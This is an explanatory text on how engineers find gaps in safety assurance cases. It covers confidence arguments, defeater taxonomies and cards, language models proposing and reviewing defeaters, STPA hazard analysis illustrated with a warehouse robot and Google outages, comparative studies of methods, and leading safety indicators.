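Authors need a place to explain why a challenged step still deserves trust. If they put every explanation in the main argument, readers can find it hard to see how the design controls the hazards. Hawkins and colleagues therefore put these explanations in a separate confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The safety argument then contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The author connects the two arguments at assurance claim points, which appear in a GSN diagram as small black rectangles on the links.

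Each link makes an assertion that somebody can question:

- A link from a claim to its sub-claims asserts that the sub-claims are enough to support it.
- A link to a context or an assumption asserts that this information is right for the system and free of errors.
- A link to an item of evidence asserts that the evidence is trustworthy and that it suits the claim.

Evidence can be trustworthy without being suitable. The robot's brake report is trustworthy if the testers used calibrated equipment and followed their procedure. But if the test robot was empty, the report is still unsuitable for a claim about loaded robots.

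A confidence argument has to support three points: there are good reasons to believe the assertion, somebody has identified the remaining doubts, and those doubts are small enough to accept. For the robot, the author would have to list the remaining doubts about comparing the two distances, and a careful author might think of the walking person while doing so.

However, someone can follow this structure without being careful. In their insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues consider one of these arguments simple to write because safety engineers widely accept the strategy of going through a system's hazards one by one. Whoever writes the robot's argument could just as easily justify comparing stopping and detection distances by saying that engineers often do so, without asking what the comparison leaves out.

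Covering every link also takes more work as a case grows. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) uses an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. That case has 506 nodes and so at least 505 links. Hawkins and colleagues accept that people writing large cases may have to choose which links to cover, and they would start with those that matter most for reducing risk. They report that separating the arguments made them clearer and the core argument smaller, but they base this on preliminary experience, without a measured comparison.

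### Lists of known defeaters

A reviewer who does not know where to start can use a list of ways arguments have failed before. Greenwell and colleagues published a classification of fallacies in safety arguments in 2006. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) adopts its 18 types, which cover irrelevant reasons, unacceptable premises and insufficient support. The fallacy of composition, for example, is assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole, such as concluding that the robot is safe because its sensor, controller and brakes each passed their tests.

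Another fallacy is arguing from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. Hawkins and colleagues come close to this when they argue that a word processor did not corrupt the pump's design document because nobody has reported such defects. Their stronger reason is that tests of the actual pump would probably reveal an error in the document.

Fallacies are one of the seven categories in Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy. The examples in this table apply the categories to the robot.

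| Category | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Every part passed its own test, so the author concludes that the robot is safe |
| Context of use | Workers stack boxes that hide people from the sensor |
| Validity of evidence | The testers used an empty robot |
| Requirements | No requirement gives the speed at which people may approach |
| Structure of the system | There is one sensor and no backup |
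| Adversaries | An intruder sends the robot a command |
| Uncertainty | The sensor's readings vary at random |

To build the taxonomy, the researchers searched for papers published from 2004 to 2024 and kept those that contained defeaters. They also included arguments their own team had written for small drones. Two researchers independently labelled the defeaters and then agreed on common categories. The taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments from 10 papers, because few organisations publish their safety cases. It shows that defeaters vary widely but not how often each type occurs. The researchers applied it to a drone safety case they were developing but have not tested whether it helps other reviewers find more gaps.

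Gohar and colleagues also warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of anything new. Reviewers still have to come up with the specific questions themselves. In the robot example, the category "requirements" might lead a reviewer to ask how fast people approach, but it could just as easily lead to a question about the battery.

### A card for each defeater

Reviewers also need to record defeaters in enough detail for others to use them. The same research group found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good records and designed a standard form around them. Its fields cover what the defeater affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how people have responded.

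Two of the fields are especially useful for assurance gaps. "Underlying assumptions" lists the premises that the defeater itself depends on. For the defeater about the walking person, one premise is that people sometimes walk towards the robot. "Operational context" lists the conditions in which the defeater applies, such as aisles that people can enter while robots are driving. If the warehouse closed an aisle to people, the defeater would no longer apply there. If it later reopened the aisle, the card would help people see that the defeater applied again.

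One of the researchers' examples is a drone that combines a camera, radar and radio signals from other aircraft to detect obstacles. In its safety case, the combination counts as extra protection. According to the card, partial obstruction of the view or radar clutter can make the sensors disagree, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists the assumption that sensor noise follows the same statistical pattern in every environment. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This should help with glare, another trigger on the card, but not with radar clutter. A reader can spot the mismatch because the causes and the remedy are on the same card.

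Gohar and colleagues tested the form on this drone and on a molecular device, and published 12 more cards for seven systems. They filled in the cards themselves, so the examples show that the form works for different technologies, but they do not show that it helps other people find gaps. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which somebody makes a case look robust by recording many harmless defeaters and leaving out the serious ones.

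### Defeaters proposed by language models

A safety case for air traffic control may be longer than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges*. Researchers have therefore tried to use language models to find defeaters. Gohar and colleagues presented an early attempt, CoDefeater, in 2024, and Rohlinger and colleagues describe it as a preliminary success.

Also in 2024, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 generate defeaters for nine parts of two assurance cases, one for the CERN protection system and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed the resulting 172 defeaters, which two reviewers had scored separately. The reviewers gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it described the flaw, its location in the case and the reason it mattered. A score of 1 meant the description was generic, and 2 meant it was specific and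 reasonable.

One of the CERN defeaters was the objection that the case relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam, and assumed that its warnings would always come in time. A human reviewer might raise this kind of objection about a hidden assumption. The defeater received 2 points for the flaw and its location and 1 for the reason.

The reviewers often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

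κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the share of scores on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the cruise control case, the reviewers gave the same score to the reasons in 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly below zero. Across both cases and all three parts of a defeater, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

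These figures do not mean that the defeaters were bad. One reviewer gave the top score to 55 of the 75 cruise control reasons and the other gave it to 50, and each gave zero to only one. Their disagreements were mostly about which reasons were too generic. A more serious limit is that the scores do not measure how many gaps GPT-4 missed or how many of its objections were new to the engineers.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to score defeaters, mostly using ones on which the reviewers had agreed, and tested it on ones where the reviewers had disagreed. Its average F1 score was 0.84 out of 1. The reviewers agreed too rarely for any program to match both so often, so this measure appears to count a score as correct if it matches either reviewer. Against one reviewer at a time, the program's F1 scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. It gave the top score to 40 of the 42 cruise control defeaters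 in the test, and a program that gave all of them the top score would probably have done about as well. This is weak evidence that software can tell a good defeater from a poor one.

Rohlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Graydon, one of the NASA researchers who tested confidence calculations. He found that researchers working on defeaters had redefined them as hazards or failure conditions, which differ from flaws in an argument. This suggests that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. "Unless the wind is stronger than expected" is a hazard condition that a drone's hazard analysis should already include. "Unless the person walks towards the robot" can be a hazard condition too, but it also shows that comparing two distances is not enough. A language model that produces long lists of possible failures may help with hazard analysis without examining the argument.

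### Language models as reviewers

*LLMs as Judges* gave language models a broader task, reviewing assurance cases against four criteria: whether a reader can understand the argument, whether it follows the rules of the notation, whether it expresses enough to support its claims, and whether it withstands criticism. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four cases under three kinds of instructions. The researchers repeated every combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

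The models' average ratings of the cases were fairly similar, from 2.5 to 3.75 on a scale where 1 means entirely correct and 5 means entirely wrong. But their individual ratings agreed only about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A developer might therefore get a reassuring rating from one model and a worrying one from another.

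One of the researchers rated how informative each review was, again with 1 as the best score, and the instructions made a large difference. Reviews averaged between 2.65 and 3.65 when the instructions only described the criterion, and between 1.1 and 2.05 when they also broke the review into steps. Even so, some reviews were too generic or contained invented problems, and the researchers concluded that people still had to refine them.

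An informative review can still be incorrect or incomplete. The researchers had no agreed list of defects in the four cases, so they could not calculate what share the models found. The cases were also small, with no more than 76 elements each. All four models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Researchers could test models by deleting known assumptions from finished cases and counting how many each model identifies as missing.

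Unsupported claims are easier to find than unstated assumptions because they are visible in the text. DeepSeek-R1 objected that one case claimed to control the hazard of a pump delivering too much of a drug, but gave no argument or evidence for this. The assumption that people stand still leaves no visible gap in the robot's diagram, so a model could find it only by reasoning about the warehouse.

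### Checking what a case means with logic

Murugesan and colleagues use logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from written facts and rules. They first rewrite each statement in a case to give an object, a property and an environment. In "The robot stops within 1.6 m on a dry floor", the object is the robot, the property is stopping within 1.6 m and the environment is the dry floor. Their software translates the whole case into this form, and a reasoning program called s(CASP) checks it against rules people have written.

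Consistency rules list properties that cannot be true together. In an everyday example, a case argues that a young driver is safe because he has never had an accident, but one of his testimonials mentions a minor one. Adequacy rules list everything a claim needs beneath it. Completeness rules require every object of the same type to have a certain property. For ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones, a completeness rule required every assessment to be finished. The program reported that the case did not show that the security assessment was finished. It can also report defeaters that block the top claim because nobody has resolved them.

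Suppose the robot's developers write a rule that every type of human movement needs a stopping test. If their list of movements includes standing and walking, the program will report that walking has no test. If the list includes only standing, the program will report nothing. Somebody has to add walking to the list, but the program will then apply the same rule to every later version of the robot's case.

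Murugesan and colleagues say that people who write and evaluate assurance cases responded positively to trials in aviation and nuclear power. The researchers do not report how many defects the program found or missed. Someone also has to write the rules and check the translation. The researchers say they made limited use of language models to help with the translation.

### Authors who look for confirmation

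The developers of a system usually want to show that it is safe, so they may notice evidence in its favour and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias. Hawkins discusses the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. He concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the case with proper skill and care.

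Hawkins thinks the remedy is a better process, not another notation. In his method, authors stop after each level of the argument, look for significant challenges to what they have just written, and answer them before continuing. Many projects leave criticism to a reviewer at the end, when changing the design is expensive and the authors have a strong reason to defend what they have. Developers can still change the system in response to an early challenge. If whoever wrote the robot's argument thought of the walking person while the design was still on paper, the developers could choose a sensor with a longer range.

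A weakness of the method is that it relies on people to correct their own bias. An author who has always pictured people standing still may do so again when looking for challenges. Hawkins therefore keeps independent review as a separate stage, and expects it to bring in contrary evidence from elsewhere and reveal unstated assumptions. But *LLMs as Judges* explains that independent reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, and in a large case may spend their effort on presentation instead of the argument.

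Hawkins also recommends keeping a record of challenges that the author has answered. Readers can then judge the answers and tell a case that has withstood many serious challenges from one that nobody challenged. Software could hide these records from the main diagram and display them on request.

Hawkins illustrates the method with an infusion pump whose list of hazards contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. He raises five challenges at the first level, including that patients might modify the pump and that the list might be incomplete. Tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof answer the challenge about modification. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients had allergic reactions to the materials, so Hawkins adds this hazard to the case. The example shows how the method works, but Hawkins decided both what the list would omit and that the omission would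 be found. He leaves trials on more complex systems, and trials by independent developers, to future work.

### When the search may stop

After this round of challenges, the pump's case covers four hazards. It still omits electric shock, which was in the insulin pump example that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2011. Hawkins simplified his example on purpose, so the omission is not a fault in his method. But a reader who saw only the revised case, with every challenge answered, could not tell that a hazard was missing.

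No method can prove that a search for defeaters is complete. The taxonomy of Gohar and colleagues includes "unknown unknowns", such as an unforeseen phenomenon that makes a system misidentify obstacles. That defeater applies to every safety case, and no test can rule it out. It is a reminder that people's knowledge has limits, but they can't use it to decide what to check next.

Engineers have several rules for deciding when to stop challenging an argument. Hawkins asks for effort in proportion to the threat, and accepts that some levels of an argument may produce no significant challenge. Hawkins and colleagues compare the cost of reducing a doubt with the risk it leaves. In Assurance 2.0, a case can pass when no unresolved defeater could change the decision about the top claim. These rules help a team decide what to do about the defeaters it has already found, but not whether it has found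 enough of them.

The share of defeaters answered is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a team has answered eight of 10 defeaters, and the two still open are serious. The team could raise its score from 80% to 98% by adding 90 trivial defeaters and answering them all, without resolving either of the serious ones.

The overlap between separate reviewers' findings gives a better indication. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters in the robot's case, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, so a rough guess is that the second reviewer's 10 are half of all the defeaters. That suggests a total of 20, of which the two reviewers have found 16. Biologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in a similar way.

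The estimate depends on the reviewers working independently and on every defeater being equally easy to find. But both reviewers will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If two reviewers have similar training and read the same documents, they may agree on almost everything and miss the same gap. A second reviewer who has worked in the warehouse would probably add more than another expert in braking.

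Knowing the surroundings is especially important for the fleet software. A reviewer with only the robot's safety case can ask what else might make the robot move, but needs a description of the whole warehouse system to answer.

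## Finding gaps by modelling who controls what

Reviewers can easily miss what an argument's description of the system leaves out, such as the fleet software in the warehouse robot's case. Design reviews have the same weakness, because engineers can confirm that a design meets every written requirement without noticing that one is missing. To find such omissions, somebody has to analyse the warehouse itself as well as the document.

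Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding gaps by modelling who controls what. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it in the early 2000s, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in a handbook for practitioners. They start from the observation that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. In one of their examples, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington state, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars. Someone who analysed only the car and its device, without the ferry, could easily have missed this problem.

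Many older methods divide a system into components, analyse each one and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the components behave the same way separately as together and no feedback loop links them. The robot and the fleet software form such a loop, since a stop can prompt a new command. An analyst using STPA therefore models who or what controls each part of the system and examines how each command could cause harm. STPA has four steps.

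### Losses, hazards and the boundary

The analyst first lists the losses that people with a stake in the system want to prevent. For the warehouse, these might be injuries, damaged goods and late deliveries. The analyst also decides what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and recommend including the parts that its designers have some control over. In their example of a nuclear power plant, engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city.

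This advice leads to different boundaries for different people. The robot's manufacturer doesn't control the fleet software, so it could follow the advice and still leave the software out. The warehouse's owner bought both products and can ask for changes to either, so the owner's analysis should include both. The rest of this example takes the owner's point of view.

Within the boundary, the analyst identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system. The warehouse has at least three:

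- A moving robot is too close to a person to stop in time.
- A load falls off a robot.
- A robot blocks an escape route.

"Brake failure" is only one cause of the first hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who begins with component failures can easily overlook less obvious causes. The analyst links each hazard to the losses it can lead to, then reverses the hazard to get a constraint. For example, a robot must never move when it is too close to a person to stop in time.

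### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of the system's controllers and what each one controls. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Downward arrows represent commands, which Leveson and Thomas call control actions, and upward arrows represent feedback.

Each controller chooses commands using a process model, its internal picture of whatever it controls. If that picture is wrong, the controller may give a harmful command even though nothing has broken. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines on landing. Sensors in its legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

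A simple control structure for the warehouse has three levels:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | Fleet software | Set priorities, pause all robots | List of jobs and stalled robots |
| Fleet software | Robot's controller | Assign a job, move | Robot's position, "stopped" |
| Robot's controller | Motors and brakes | Drive, stop | Wheel speed, sensor readings of the path ahead |

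The robot's safety case covers only the bottom row. A controller can have a controller of its own, so the analyst has to find out what sends commands to the robot's controller, which brings the fleet software into the analysis.

The analyst can also work out what feedback each controller needs. Leveson and Thomas do this for an aircraft's brake control unit. The unit is responsible for pulsing the brakes during a skid, so it needs feedback that shows when the aircraft is skidding, such as wheel speeds. The fleet software is responsible for restarting stalled robots, so it needs feedback that distinguishes a stalled robot from one that is waiting for a person to move. But the only relevant feedback it receives is "stopped" in both cases. The owner can see this problem before examining any commands.

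People appear in the diagram in the same way as software, so the analyst has to ask what the supervisor sees and how it might mislead them. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX largely left out this question for pilots. An arrow from the supervisor to the fleet software means only that the supervisor can send a command. The analyst checks in later steps whether the software receives the command and acts on it.

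### Four questions about the "stop" command

The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen. The table applies them to the "stop" command that the robot's controller sends to the motors and brakes.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not command a stop when a person is 2 m ahead | Robot too close to a person |
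| Wrongly given | The controller commands hard braking while the robot carries an unsecured load | Load falls off |
| Given at the wrong time | The controller starts to brake more than 0.5 s after a standing person comes within 2 m | Robot too close to a person |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The controller ends the stop while a person is still in the path | Robot too close to a person |

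Each entry needs a context, because not commanding a stop is normal most of the time and becomes dangerous only when somebody is in the robot's path.

The analyst can also find the assumption that people stand still by answering the question about timing. To complete the entry, the analyst has to calculate how late the command can be, and the limit of 0.5 s applies only if the person is standing still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, even immediate braking is too late, because the two would need 2.5 m between them and they are only 2 m apart.

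To find out what could end a stop too soon, the analyst looks at the control structure and finds that the robot's controller accepts a "move" command from the fleet software. The analyst then asks the same four questions about that command. One answer is that the fleet software could send "move" while a person is in the path of a stopped robot.

This result does not depend on how the engineers implement the "stop" command. The question about duration applies only to a command that continues over time. If "stop" is a single message, the analyst finds the same problem by asking whether the robot's controller could order the motors to drive too early.

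Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but that claim covers only the ways a command can be unsafe, not the contexts in which it is unsafe. An analyst who never thinks of an unsecured load will write nothing about hard braking, even after answering all four questions.

### From an unsafe command to its causes

In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action or a badly executed command could come about. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a set of workshop slides from MIT and Google, sort scenarios by where the problem arises. The robot could start moving towards a person in four ways:

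- **Controller:** The robot reports that a person is in the way, but the fleet software restarts every robot that has stood still for a minute.
- **Feedback:** The robot reports only "stopped", and the fleet software registers it as stalled.
- **Path of the command:** The fleet software sends "move" while the path is clear, but the network delivers the command after somebody has stepped in front of the robot.
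- **Controlled process:** The robot receives no command, but its brakes do not hold it on a sloping floor.

These scenarios need different remedies. A "path clear" message would help with the missing feedback but not with the late command, which could instead carry an expiry time. A rule that the robot must not move while its own sensor detects a person would protect against the first three scenarios, provided that the sensor detects everyone in the path, but it would not prevent the robot from rolling down a slope.

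Thomas and colleagues give a software example in which an engineer responds to a faulty release by returning a service to its previous version. In one scenario, the service receives the right command, but nothing happens because someone earlier applied an emergency fix by hand. A safeguard blocked the command because the service's state no longer matched its records. The safeguard worked as designed, so a search for broken components would not find the problem.

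### Comparing the scenarios with the assurance case

The resulting list of scenarios can show what an existing assurance case leaves out. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) used the method this way to check the coverage of a sketch of an AI safety case.

To make the comparison, the analyst takes each scenario and looks for a claim in the case that the system prevents it or keeps it from causing harm. If there is such a claim, the analyst checks whether evidence supports it under the conditions of the scenario. A scenario that only an assumption rules out gets a mark of its own. For the robot, part of the result might be:

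| Scenario | What the robot's case contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes are too weak on a dry floor | Brake tests on a dry floor | Supported |
| The brakes are too weak because the floor is wet | The assumption that the floor is dry | Assumed |
| The person walks towards the robot | Nothing | No claim covers it |
| The fleet software registers a stall and restarts the robot | A context element that limits the analysis to the robot | No claim covers it |
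| A technician leaves a cover on the sensor | Nothing | No claim covers it |
| Hard braking makes the load slide off | Nothing | No claim covers it |

The analyst should compare whole scenarios, because one unsafe control action can have several causes. For example, the controller might fail to command a stop because the sensor has broken or because somebody has covered it. Evidence in the case that the robot detects a broken sensor covers only the first cause, so an analyst who just ticked off "stop not given" would miss the second.

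The top claim seems to cover the restart by the fleet software, but the analyst should mark that scenario as uncovered, because nothing beneath the claim deals with it.

Analysts can also check each claim in the case against the scenarios. If a claim matches none of them, either the claim is unnecessary or the STPA has missed something. For example, a claim that the battery cannot catch fire would show the analyst that the list of hazards omits fire.

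### Google's use of STPA

Google uses STPA to look for design flaws that could interrupt its services. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain why in an article for USENIX, a computing association, and describe a 2021 outage that involved a program called a quota rightsizer. The program reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota.

In 2021 the rightsizer received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene if the new quota was wrong, but it never notified anyone of the pending change. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

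The system was in a hazardous state for those weeks, although the service was still running. The delay could protect the service only if somebody knew about the reduction, but this assumption was unstated and nothing in the design ensured it.

Google's engineers found this kind of problem when they applied STPA to the rightsizer. The unsafe control action was reducing a quota below what the service needed. The engineers had studied the program's method for adjusting quotas closely, but they understood less about the complicated calculation of each service's usage that it relied on. If the usage figure was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and still cause an outage. The USENIX article does not make clear whether the engineers did this analysis before or after the outage. The incident therefore illustrates how STPA works, but it is weak evidence that the method would have predicted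 the failure.

Google also ran a pilot study in 2021. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. The study concluded that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Thomas and colleagues report a more recent STPA that took 26 hours of engineers' time and found seven critical flaws in a design the company had already approved. They say fixing the flaws prevented a major outage for all users in a region.

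These are the company's own accounts, partly written with one of the handbook's authors. They describe successes, and their claims about prevented outages concern events that did not happen. They also do not compare STPA's findings with what the same engineers would have found in the same time using another method. The flaws may well have been real and important, but the accounts do not show how many others STPA missed.

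### Difficulties in teaching the method

Google's training programme provides some evidence of how much skill STPA requires. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes several attempts to teach it since 2021. Participants in the first courses found existing examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but did not see how they applied to software.

The instructors then taught only the control structure, in a two-day workshop. The seven participants each modelled a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about all seven to give useful advice. The hardest part to teach was how much detail to include. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, even when the system consists of millions of lines of code. Combining too much into one box can hide the interaction that matters, while combining too little makes the diagram impossible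 to follow.

This choice also matters for the robot. An analyst who drew one box labelled "robot system" around the robot's controller and the fleet software would hide the "move" command that passes between them.

A later three-day workshop covered all four steps. Only about half of those who registered attended, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google has since been developing recorded lessons with templates so that engineers can start analysing their own systems as they learn. Holthaus still expects an experienced analyst to join them later.

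### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that those methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Independent comparisons are important because Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method. Two of these compare STPA with methods that many engineers already use.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each component can fail and follows the effects upwards, for example from a dirty sensor to a late detection to a collision. Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event, such as a collision, and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Either method could include the fleet software, but only if somebody first listed it as a component or thought of it as a cause.

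*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared all three methods. The researchers randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft, using a different method for each. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours per analysis to identify safety requirements for the software.

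| Method | Average share of the requirements listed | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The types included missing inputs, wrong outputs and missing feedback. The differences in the share of requirements and the extra time STPA took were both statistically significant. The students found no method significantly easier to use or understand than the others.

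Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of a known set of items that is found. But nobody had a complete list of the requirements for these systems. They divided the number of requirements each method produced by the total for all three, and the three averages add up to 100%. The figures therefore appear to show each method's share of the combined output. A group that split one requirement into three would have scored higher, and a requirement that all the groups missed would not have affected the result.

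The second measure is more relevant to assurance gaps because it concerns different types of requirement. On average, STPA missed 30% of the types that the three methods found between them. This conflicts with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, at least when beginners use it for two hours. STPA's lead over FMEA was also small on this measure.

The experiment produced only nine group reports, three for each method, so one unusually good or careless group could have changed the averages. STPA users listed about 36% more requirements than FMEA users, partly because they worked about 23% longer. The results suggest that STPA can help beginners find more requirements, but they do not show how experienced engineers would perform.

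Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, concluded instead from a case study that the two methods delivered similar results. The system they studied warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. They carried out an FMEA and compared it qualitatively with an STPA of the same system from an earlier study, *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*.

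One possible reason is that the FMEA covered software defects, interface errors and problems with signals between hardware and software, as well as broken components. It could therefore find some of the interactions that STPA is meant to reveal. The STPA results were also available before the FMEA, which would have made it easier for anyone who knew them to identify the same problems again. FMEA still considers only one cause of an effect at a time, whereas some accidents need two conditions together.

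Another study, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, favoured STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which engineers examine what happens if a system's functions go wrong. Together, the comparisons support using STPA alongside an existing analysis, particularly for software and interactions between components. They do not justify discarding the existing analysis, because even the experiment that favoured STPA suggests that other methods can find things STPA misses.

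### What STPA leaves open

STPA can reveal that an earlier boundary was too narrow, but it needs a boundary of its own. If the warehouse's owner does not know that a maintenance company can restart robots remotely, the control structure will have no arrow for the company's commands, and nobody will ask the four questions about them. The owner can reduce this risk by asking the supplier to list every source of a "move" command and checking the list against the robot's log of received commands.

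The control structure also omits most physical relationships. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually show how close components are to each other or how a fire might spread. In the warehouse, stacked boxes can hide a person from the sensor. The analyst may think of this when asking why feedback could be missing, but would notice it much more easily by walking through the aisles.

The results depend on the analyst's knowledge and the time spent. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a presentation about organising a training programme on generative AI, describes an analysis that took about 50 hours over four months as "not exhaustive". A list of scenarios can therefore look systematic and still be incomplete. Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the collision avoidance study had two teams apply STPA to the same system, so neither shows how much the results vary between analysts.

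STPA also does not estimate the probability of harm. The analyst considers the worst case and keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a backup is likely to prevent an accident. This makes it harder to dismiss a hazard by relying on an untested safeguard, but it can produce more scenarios than a project can deal with at once. The analyst can rank them by the severity of the resulting losses. That ranking would not separate a restart by the fleet software from a brake that fails to hold on a slope, because either could kill someone.

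Leveson and Thomas object to probabilities based on random failures because software and people do not fail randomly. The objection applies to the fleet software, which would send the same wrong command every time it received the same misleading feedback. However, the owner still has to decide what to fix first, and could do so by estimating how often a robot stops with a person in its path, how often the fleet software restarts it before the person leaves, and how often a collision follows. These estimates may be rough, but they are possible only because the analysis identified the scenario.

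## Checking assumptions while the system is in use

STPA gives the warehouse's owner a list of scenarios and the conditions that prevent them, but the list describes the warehouse as it was on the day of the analysis. Brakes wear, suppliers release updates and staff find shortcuts, so somebody has to keep checking that those conditions still hold.

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes a way to check assumptions while a system is in use. It borrows from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that somebody must act to prevent an accident. Many companies already track general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, but Leveson argues that decades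 of effort on these have brought little progress. Her method instead derives indicators from the assumptions behind each particular system.

### From an assumption to a warning sign

The work starts with finding the assumptions behind the safety design. Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. It must work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. The engineers assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it in the following 20 years, and many of the device's calculations depend on that assumption. Because they wrote it down, somebody can compare it with traffic counts and redo the calculations if traffic becomes denser than they assumed.

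The next step is to protect each assumption and choose signs that it is weakening. For the robot's dry floor, the plan might be:

| Part of the plan | Purpose | For the dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping action | Keeps the assumption true | The cleaning machine works only while the robots are parked |
| Hedging action | Prepares for the assumption to fail | After a weak stop, the robots slow to 1 m/s |
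| Signpost | Triggers a planned review when an expected change occurs | The owner orders a new floor coating |
| Leading indicator | Warns that the assumption is weakening | The robots brake less sharply than last month |

A signpost works only for changes that somebody expects. For the rest, Leveson recommends periodic checks of whether the assumptions still hold.

For each indicator, the plan states the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it has failed. Leveson wants people to decide on the action in advance, because they tend to explain away unwelcome news. She adds that an independent group may have to do the checking, since project managers are under pressure to stay on budget and on schedule.

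### Vulnerability instead of likelihood

Nobody can monitor every assumption, so Leveson asks which ones could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She treats these as vulnerable and as candidates for monitoring, however unlikely their failure seems, and prioritizes them by the severity of the harm that would result. An analyst could instead rank assumptions by the chance that each is false and the risk if it is, but Leveson distrusts such estimates.

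Her case rests partly on estimates that proved badly wrong. For the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, the assumed rate of trouble was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, a rate nearly 400 times as high. She also cites research on biased judgement, which found that people who cannot imagine how an event would happen tend to conclude that it is improbable, and that many stop searching after finding one possible cause. Analysts can therefore judge a hazard "very unlikely" early on and drop it from the list before anyone has studied its causes.

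Leveson accepts that people can reasonably argue that "plausible" is just a vaguer word for "likely", but replies that a choice between two categories leaves less room for error than a number. The choice still takes judgement. For example, she proposes to consider anything whose likelihood is not zero, yet sets aside a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible. Two categories also cannot rank the robot's assumptions. A sensible compromise is to use vulnerability to decide which assumptions go on the list, and rough probabilities only to decide how often to check each one.

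### Measurements attached to claims

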